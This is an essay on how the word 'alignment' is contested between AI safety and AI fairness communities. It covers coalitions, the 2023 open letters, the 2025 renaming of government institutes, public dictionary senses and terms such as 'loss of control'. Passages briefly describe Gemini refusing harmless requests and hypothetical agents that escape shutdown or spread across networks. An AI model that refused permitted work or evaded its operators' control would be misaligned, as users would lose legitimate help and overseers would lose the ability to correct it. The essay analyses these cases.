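Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sets of concerns are connected. Today's policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so anyone worried about superhuman machines has a reason to care about present regulation. People who study privacy or biased algorithms could in turn use the long-term community's forecasts.

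Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, turned this into a political strategy. They assumed that a community has much more influence on policy when it is united than when it is split into subgroups, and they worried that policymakers would start to treat quarrelling experts as rival interest groups. They proposed borrowing the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without settling why. They credited such agreements with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible, and recommended them when a disagreement looked intractable and a practical question was urgent.

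Suppose a bill would require AI companies to let outsiders test a model before its release. One supporter wants the testers to look for racial bias, and another wants them to look for signs that the model deceives its overseers. Both can back the bill, but they may disagree later, when an official has to decide which tests to fund. Stix and Maas warn that agreements of this kind can break down suddenly because nobody has worked out how far they extend.

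Stix and Maas's historical examples suggest that unity helps, but they don't prove it. In the early 2000s nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public, most famously in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to promote responsible development. In the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-missile defences largely agreed on concrete policy goals, persuaded officials, and helped make possible the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. But those scientists opposed a single kind of weapon, and people worried about parole scores have no equally obvious target in common with people worried about AI takeovers.

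Stix and Maas suggested four areas for joint work: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, regulation of military AI, protection against AI-made disinformation, and protection of citizens from systems that covertly shape their views. None of these is mainly about the two communities' central concerns, biased decisions and machines that resist correction.

Stix and Maas also warned against agreeing on too little. They describe a vague agreement as the worst of both worlds, because it produces no policy and makes it harder for people to discuss their differences openly. A principle that developers should be responsible doesn't commit its supporters to anything, whereas a certification scheme that names particular safety tests does. "AI should be aligned with human values" is vague in the same way as the principle. The argument therefore supports working together on specific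 bills, which a shared word could make harder.

### Which allies does work on control need?

In 2022 Paul Christiano gave people who work on control a reason to avoid some uses of the word "alignment." His own concern was intent alignment, and he put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10 to 20 percent. He was happy for researchers to test alignment techniques on existing products. But he feared that if companies presented extremely conservative, inoffensive chatbots as alignment's great successes, people who found those chatbots frustrating would turn against alignment altogether.

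Christiano thought such people would be blaming the wrong thing. Developers who can align a chatbot can make different choices about whether it writes sexual content or comments on current politics. He wanted customers and regulators to argue about those choices without losing sight of a demand he thought should be uncontroversial, namely that nobody should release an AI with a significant risk of killing everyone.

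Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, replied that he shared this fear but that the safety community was causing far more hostility by neglecting present harms. Many of its critics worked on problems such as bias and unemployment, and he thought they should have been allies, especially in influencing governments. He had recently talked to several sympathetic outsiders who hesitated to get involved because they felt the community dismissed their concerns.

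Casper also expected work on present harms to be useful for control. Laws against discriminatory AI need definitions of harm and ways for victims to seek redress. He argued that once officials have built these procedures, the same ones could slow the release of a more dangerous system. This depends on what the law covers. An office that checks whether hiring software treats men and women equally would have staff and legal powers, but it might have no authority over an AI model that a company uses only internally.

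Some readers of Casper's post drew the opposite political conclusion. One commenter thought that safety researchers most needed to influence the people building AI, and that these builders regarded most people working on near-term AI safety as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". The commenter thought safety researchers could earn the builders' trust by making clear that they were different. Another comment recommended that safety researchers simply put less effort into good relations with the other community.

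Christiano worried about annoyed customers and Casper about resentful advocates, so both could be right. But Casper's claim that the second danger was "overwhelmingly clear" goes well beyond what a few months of conversations can show. He and the commenters disagreed about who holds power. Courting engineers at a handful of companies makes sense if those companies will decide how safely AI develops, even if it offends fairness advocates, but the advocates are worth having as allies if legislatures will decide.

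### The pause letter and its footnote

The first large test came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had argued for bridging the two sets of concerns, also signed, as did Gillian Hadfield, who in 2018 had described fairness problems as alignment problems.

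"Aligned" appears once in the body of the letter, as the sixth of eight adjectives describing what AI systems should become. The letter doesn't specify what they should be aligned to. Its questions about the future cover propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, but the letter doesn't mention bias or discrimination.

Its first footnote does cite both literatures to support the claim that advanced AI poses profound risks. It lists "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. "Stochastic Parrots" is a 2021 FAccT paper about large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whom the footnote lists under a pseudonym.

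The four did not welcome the citation. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. She said that ignoring harms that were already happening was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru and Bender also criticised the letter, and on 31 March the paper's authors issued a formal response, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Three days later, the research institute Data & Society endorsed their response in *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) and urged governments to protect people from AI systems already in use.

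This is how a merger can harm work on justice. A citation lends authority, and the letter cited a paper on one set of problems to support a campaign about another. Mitchell's complaint would have applied equally if the letter had never used the word "aligned". The Future of Life Institute's funding added to the distrust. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

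The two sides' demands overlapped more than their quarrel suggested. Data & Society wanted government regulation to hold AI companies accountable. The pause letter also called for new regulators, audits by outside experts and liability for harm caused by AI. The two sides could have supported at least some of these measures for different reasons, in an incompletely theorized agreement, but the critics would have had to work with people whose motives they distrusted. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* agreed that misinformation, effects on jobs and safety were real risks, but objected to the letter's account of them.

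Two months later, industry leaders and researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't mention present harms or use the word "alignment". Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. An opinion piece in Scientific American responded that the real threat lay in harms such as wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

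### The fight over "safety"

The dispute in 2023 was over the word "safety". In the journal Science, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson asked, *AI safety on whose terms?* In the abstract, which the Social Science Research Council reproduces, they observed that large companies were funding AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on the most general AI models. Lazar and Nelson judged the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate for critical questions.

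Lazar and Nelson did not want to abandon the word. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says they want more research that considers an AI system's risks within the wider social system it belongs to. He also helped organise the Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety in November 2023, according to MINT Lab. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) went further, arguing that work on bias, misinformation and privacy belongs to AI safety as much as anything else does, so people should judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits.

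Others thought that broadening "safety" would not be enough. A coalition can include everyone's concerns in a definition without changing its priorities. On 1 November 2023, during the British AI safety summit, the American vice-president Kamala Harris defined safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, noted that many people applauded Harris for mentioning current harms, but objected that her speech still tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI".

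The word "harm" proved easier to share. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported in 2023 that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind had signed the same statement against AI harms. When Nelson publicised it, she quoted a working group that considered both present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" urgent. This was close to what Stix and Maas had hoped for, but the success was modest, because a DeepMind researcher doesn't necessarily work on loss of control, and it is much easier to agree that two problems are urgent than to agree on a law.

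### Two institutes change their names

The British and American governments both removed "safety" from their AI institutes' names in 2025. In February, Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the new name was meant to emphasise, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse. It then says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

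Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* instead called the announcement a significant departure from the institute's original mandate. The institute's grants support eWeek's view. In 2024 it invited research on whether AI assistants for police call handlers would reinforce social biases, so bias had been one of its subjects, though never the main one.

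Groups concerned with present harms objected to the change. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, as saying he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* addressed another part of the change, a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It warned that the most advanced AI models can endanger national security when armed forces adopt them, because the models are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

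Later in 2025 the same British institute launched the Alignment Project, so a government that had just set bias aside was still willing to fund alignment. By then many academics were also using the word for bias, but this did not protect work on fairness, and the association with fairness did not prevent work on control from getting the money.

In the United States, neither concern kept a clear place in the government's AI safety work. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Bias isn't on that list, and neither is loss of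 control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The statement comes closest when it mentions "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems, but there it refers to systems made by America's adversaries.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the centre as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name". The statement supports both readings. The centre would still test models for dangerous abilities, as safety researchers wanted, but it would also defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

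### Did the backlash come?

Seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, President Trump signed an order that looks at first like the backlash Christiano had predicted. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) criticizes an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when people asked for pictures. It blames training that put "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) ahead of accuracy. It also calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a word that writers on catastrophic risk usually reserve for threats to humanity's survival.

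The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The models' answers must be truthful about facts, indicate uncertainty, and be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing the standing instructions it gives the model. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge it for removing the model. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else.

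Christiano had foreseen the grievance, but the order never mentions alignment. It targets DEI, so in this case people who disliked how chatbots had been trained did not blame the technical field he wanted to protect. The order even depends on that field, because an agency that demands truthful, neutral answers is asking developers to make their models match a standard it has chosen, and preference training is one of the main ways to do that. The federal government is a very large customer, and Christiano had expected customers to choose such standards.

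The order did much more damage to the vocabulary of fairness research. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that it says DEI puts into AI models, although it also condemns discrimination by race or sex. A fairness researcher who compares how a chatbot describes men and women is looking for bias in the older sense. Under the order, a developer who corrects the difference might have to show that the correction isn't an ideological judgement. "Bias" had become at least as contested as "alignment", and each side accused the other of introducing bias into the models.

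### One enemy, two kinds of law

American states had meanwhile been passing or considering laws on both concerns. Some dealt with discrimination by algorithms. California was considering a bill that would require large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill. In 2025, supporters of President Trump's main budget bill tried to include a provision limiting state regulation of AI, but the provision failed, according to Newsio's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks claims* (2025).

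People who wanted either kind of law had a reason to oppose federal limits on both, because a ban on state rules would take away whatever their own state had passed. They could see that without a common theory of AI or a common word. This is the best case for Stix and Maas's approach, since the two groups shared an interest in a specific piece of legislation.

The administration also treated the two kinds of law as one problem. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy". A week later he said its real agenda was to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to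 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks thus grouped requirements to publish safety protocols with diversity measures, though the two have little to do with each other.

This comes closer to what Christiano feared. Resentment of inoffensive chatbots had reached a company known for its concern with catastrophic risk. Separate terms would have done little to prevent this, because Sacks made the connection through the word "woke" and California politics. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) took Sacks's core claim to be that talk of AI safety was merely a commercial tactic, and called this claim convenient for people who wanted AI to develop faster. Anthropic disputed that it was woke. It was trying to keep the administration's goodwill and had little to gain from presenting itself as an ally of fairness advocates.

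Sacks also had a view of which dangers were real. The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes him warning of "AI that lies to you" and rewrites history for a political purpose. According to Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*, Republicans argue that state laws on algorithmic discrimination force developers to build DEI into their models, and Democrats reply that the real risk is powerful systems without oversight.

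Stix and Maas had listed protection from disinformation and manipulation as natural common ground. Sacks and the supporters of the laws he attacked would presumably agree that AI shouldn't distort the truth, but they disagree about whether those laws cause distortion or correct it. Stix and Maas had warned about this sort of agreement, which lasts only until someone asks what it requires.

### Did joint statements need the word?

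The broadest coalition of 2025 formed around a proposed ban on developing superintelligence. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Over 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which described them as a bipartisan coalition. The statement uses neither "alignment" nor "bias", and it expresses the concern with control through the word "controllably", which needs no explanation.

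| Text | Who signed or issued it | Does it use "alignment" or "aligned"? | What it says about bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 27,565 people by early May, including Russell, Musk and Ó hÉigeartaigh | "Aligned", once, in a list of adjectives | Nothing |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | More than 350 people, including Altman, Hassabis and Hinton | No | Nothing |
| British announcement, February 2025 | UK government | No | The institute will not focus on it |
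| American announcement, June 2025 | Department of Commerce | No | Nothing |
| Order on "woke AI", July 2025 | President Trump | No | Models must be free of ideological bias |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 50,000 people | No | Nothing |

All three statements that people could sign gathered support without relying on "alignment". Each asked for something a reader could picture, such as a six-month pause or a ban. They didn't appeal to fairness either, which may partly explain why people of different parties could sign the last one. A sentence about racial discrimination would have attracted some of the people Casper wanted as allies and driven away others.

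Safety advocates who approach conservatives face this trade-off. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a post published after Trump's 2024 victory, describes months of pitching ideas about advanced AI to Republican lawmakers. An earlier survey by the same writers covered alignment researchers and members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and more than 98 percent of respondents were not conservative. A field with so few conservatives is easy to portray as partisan. Closer ties with fairness advocates would make that easier, but they might also bring support from Democratic states, where some of the laws that Sacks attacked began.

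By 2026 activists who wanted to halt AI development had organised under names such as PauseAI and Stop the AI Race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a different gap, between AI safety insiders and ordinary people who are against AI. After a violent attack that year, some of those ordinary people celebrated, while safety insiders condemned it and PauseAI said that violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Unlike "alignment", the activists' names are demands, but a demand to stop AI can attract people who agree on nothing else, including how to stop it.

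## What does the public take alignment to mean?

"Alignment" is harder to understand than a demand to stop AI, and general dictionaries don't help much. As of 6 November 2026, Merriam-Webster's entry for the word gave four senses, none of them about AI: the proper adjustment of parts in relation to each other, a line or the forming of one, the ground plan of a railway or road, and an arrangement of groups or forces. The entry also shows recent sentences collected automatically from the web, and the latest were about a basketball team, a court case in Alaska, two brands and the body clock.

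The *alignment* entry in the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary doesn't mention AI either. Its closest definition is "a situation in which something is in the correct relationship with something else". Dictionary.com's entry for *alignment* covers the front wheels of a car and agreement among people or nations with a common cause.

These older meanings suggest two pictures of AI alignment. A mechanic aligns a car's wheels by adjusting them to positions the manufacturer has specified, but AI developers can rarely specify what people care about. Two nations align by taking the same side while keeping their own interests. Rob Bensinger disliked the phrase "value alignment" because it evoked a similar picture, of humans and machines negotiating.

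### What explainers and official texts tell a reader

Explainers for the public cover the AI sense of alignment, usually in broad terms. *What is AI Alignment?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines alignment as making sure that a system's goals and behaviour match "what people actually want". It lists values, rules and intentions as things people want the system to match, but these can conflict, for example when a user intends to break a rule.

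In IBM's explainer *What is AI alignment?*, Jonker and Gomstyn (2024) put more emphasis on bias. They describe alignment as encoding human values and goals into AI models, and warn that models can produce biased, harmful and inaccurate outputs that don't match their creators' goals. A reader would reasonably conclude that bias is a kind of misalignment, but this explanation works only if the creators wanted an unbiased system. It doesn't cover an employer who wants software to reject women.

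Someone who first met the word in a science magazine might instead have associated it with existential risk. In December 2022, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote a column in Quanta Magazine that described a machine satisfying its objectives by always driving backwards. She explained that such anecdotes worry alignment researchers because they consider machines' inability to discern what people really want an existential risk. She traced the prominence of this view to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

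After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, "alignment" was one of Harvard's words of the year, and the psychologist Steven Pinker gave both meanings. He described the fear that a machine told to eliminate cancer might do so by exterminating humans. He said that in a milder form the word is a synonym for AI safety, which he took to include bias and deepfakes. Many people who study bias would object to "milder" because it makes bias sound like a weak version of extinction.

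Official texts are no more uniform. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent". On its own, this phrase is closest to task reliability, their name for AI that does what its makers or users want, but it doesn't specify whose intent matters. They add that the Act's discussion of auditing doesn't distinguish between their three senses of alignment.

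The fullest official definition is in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts. It defines alignment as a system's "propensity" to use its abilities in line with what people intend, value or consider proper. Those people may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. If a chatbot writes fake restaurant reviews at a user's request, its behaviour is aligned with the user but misaligned with the restaurant's future customers.

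The word "propensity" also separates what a system tends to do from what it can do. A model that would try to help build a weapon but lacks the ability is misaligned by this definition. A speech recogniser that fails on unfamiliar accents might not be, because it lacks a capability. The definition therefore covers some kinds of unfairness more clearly than others.

| Source | What is aligned | To what | Closest sense |
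|---|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster | No AI sense | – | None |
| Stanford HAI | A system's goals and behaviour | What people want | Task reliability or social judiciousness |
| Jonker and Gomstyn | AI models | Human values and goals | Task reliability or social judiciousness |
| EU AI Act | AI models | Human intent | Task reliability |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A system's propensity to use its capabilities | The intentions, values or norms of whoever is relevant | Any of the three, including takeover avoidance |

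### What readers hear

*Alignment*, a July 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, is a small example of how people outside the field react to the word. It discussed the scientific society AAAI's announcement of a special track on AI alignment at its next conference. The track's topics ranged from modelling human preferences to controlling superintelligence, and included letting affected communities help shape the values that AI systems align to.

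The post described "alignment" as an old word taking on new meanings, and suggested that the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons may have had some influence. A character's alignment in the game is its moral outlook. Most versions combine lawful, neutral or chaotic with good, neutral or evil, which gives nine alignments. A tyrant, for example, can be lawful and evil. Alignment in this sense describes one character and doesn't require agreement with anyone, so a player might wonder which alignment an "aligned" AI has.

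The author also counted search results for research containing "alignment" and compared them with results for research containing "results", to account for the overall growth of the literature. For every 100 works containing "results", there were about 10 containing "alignment" in 1970–1974, 161 in 2010–2014 and 54 in 2020–2024. The word became common in research before its AI sense spread, then became relatively less common. These counts can't isolate the AI sense because they include other uses, such as the alignment of genetic sequences in biology.

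Eleven comments followed. One reader recalled a manager saying "I am totally aligned with you", and another associated alignment with new tyres. Two readers took the announcement's reference to "human values" as a moral claim about the industry and angrily rejected it. One thought the people who deploy AI systems needed aligning more than the systems did, and the other complained that the announcement's values didn't include avoiding plagiarism.

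This complicates LaCroix and colleagues' argument that the public hears a promise of moral harmony in the word, because these readers heard the promise but weren't reassured. A few commenters on a linguistics blog are hardly a sample of the public, but LaCroix and colleagues' argument also rests on analysing how people use the word rather than asking them what they understand by it.

### Gemini's popes

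A well-known failure of Google's Gemini chatbot shows how the same behaviour can look like too much alignment or too little. In February 2024, when people asked Gemini for pictures of historical figures, some of the pictures showed them as the wrong race or sex. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

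Suppose an image generator draws 80 men and 20 women when 100 users ask for a doctor. A developer who thinks this reinforces a stereotype might correct the bias by tuning the generator to draw about 50 of each. If the same tuning applies to requests for a pope, it will introduce a factual error, because about half of the popes will be women and no woman has held the office.

The pictures of popes show too much alignment if the word means the adjustments developers make after a model's initial training, but too little if it means agreement with what users asked for. From Google's point of view, they are also a failure of task reliability, since the company hadn't wanted them.

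Social judiciousness concerns a system's effects on society, and judgments about it depend on the critic's politics. Jha and colleagues include complaints about chatbots' "woke biases" in this category, along with complaints that models worsen inequality and oppression. Someone who objects to the female popes and someone who objects to the 80 male doctors might each consider the other's remedy part of the problem. Both can call the system misaligned, though neither complaint is about a machine taking over.

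Paul Christiano had feared that product failures like Gemini's pictures would turn people against alignment research. But in his later order on "woke AI", President Trump blamed diversity policies rather than alignment research.

### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

Asking a representative sample of people to explain "alignment" or "AI safety" in their own words would be the most direct way to learn what the public understands. Large experiments have tested a related claim, often made by critics of work on catastrophic risk, that frightening stories about the future make people care less about present harms.

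Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, that May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

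Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. Not every experiment included all three questions.

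The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing such disasters, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines had less consistent effects on people's views of immediate harms.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
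| Third | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Second | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Third | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Second | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column adjusts for the number of effects that Hoes and Gilardi tested. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none of the effects were real, about three would still pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. Only the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the 5 percent threshold after adjustment, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

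Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They expected the two kinds of harm to have roughly equal impact if they occurred. So they worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs mainly because they found these harms more believable.

Some supporters of work on catastrophic risk have drawn too strong a conclusion from the study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it shows that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

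The cautious version is better because participants rated each kind of harm on its own scale, so they could be very worried about both. Newspaper editors have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so either might neglect biased software in favour of superintelligence even if the public didn't. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage.

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but not the term for the problem, so their experiments also didn't test the word "alignment". To test it, researchers could give everyone the same story about a chatbot that gives women worse career advice, call the chatbot "biased" for one group and "misaligned" for another, and then ask what had gone wrong and who should fix it. If the group that read "misaligned" more often suspected that the chatbot had goals of its own, the word would be misleading people about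 this kind of failure.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI with 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained public pressure for regulation, and they find more promise in messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. These are present harms, but none is mainly about unfair treatment of particular groups, so public concern about present harms doesn't automatically help people who work on algorithmic fairness.

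### Substitutes for "alignment"

Some people who work on catastrophic risk have adopted terms that are harder to apply to a rude or biased chatbot. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger used "AI existential safety" in a 2020 research agenda about preventing human extinction. Yudkowsky and others have used the joke term "notkilleveryoneism" online, a name that makes it hard to mistake a polite chatbot for evidence that the problem is solved. Neither term is in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

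"Loss of control", which also appears as "loss of control scenario", has been adopted much more widely in official texts. California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a bill introduced by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal all address it, and all include duties for developers to assess and reduce the relevant threats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, has a section called "Loss-of-control risk assessment".

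The term "loss of control" separates catastrophic risk from algorithmic unfairness fairly well. A parole board can stop using a biased score at any time, so prisoners can suffer an injustice without anyone losing control of the software. But loss of control differs from misalignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that a system perfectly aligned with its developer would stay controllable, while other safety measures might contain a system that wasn't aligned. Whether such measures could ever contain a highly capable system is in dispute. Aligning a system with its developer can also reduce the user's control, for instance when a chatbot refuses an instruction because of its training.

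The new term, "loss of control", is already acquiring several meanings. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". According to the paper, a chatbot that gets around a safeguard is technically a loss of control event, so the term covers both that and a machine that nobody can ever stop. One remedy is to grade incidents, as the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, does with warning levels from 0 to 5.

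The institute's definition also differs from that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Under the institute's definition, control is lost when the system's human operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. The report's glossary requires the system to be outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Suppose a company can't stop its own agent, but the business that rents it computers can switch them off. This is a loss of control under the institute's definition but not under the report's, because somebody still has control.

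Even *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses more than one wording. It quotes a definition in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and adopts it because it limits the term to catastrophic cases. If an agent spread through thousands of computers and people could remove it only by rebuilding every network, the case would meet that definition because regaining control would be extremely costly. It arguably wouldn't meet the definition in the report's glossary, because there would still be a clear path to regaining control.

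*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, though much of this discussion assumes otherwise, because enough disruption could cause the loss by itself. For example, if AI systems made a country's communications and payments unreliable, its government might be unable to govern even though no AI was pursuing power. The paper also observes that writers often closely link loss of control to misalignment without explaining what control is.

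"Loss of control" also brings back the word "control", which Yudkowsky had rejected when naming the field because it sounded adversarial. His objection matters less for a law on what companies must prevent or report, because legislators need to identify a kind of event, and "loss of control" does that better than "alignment".
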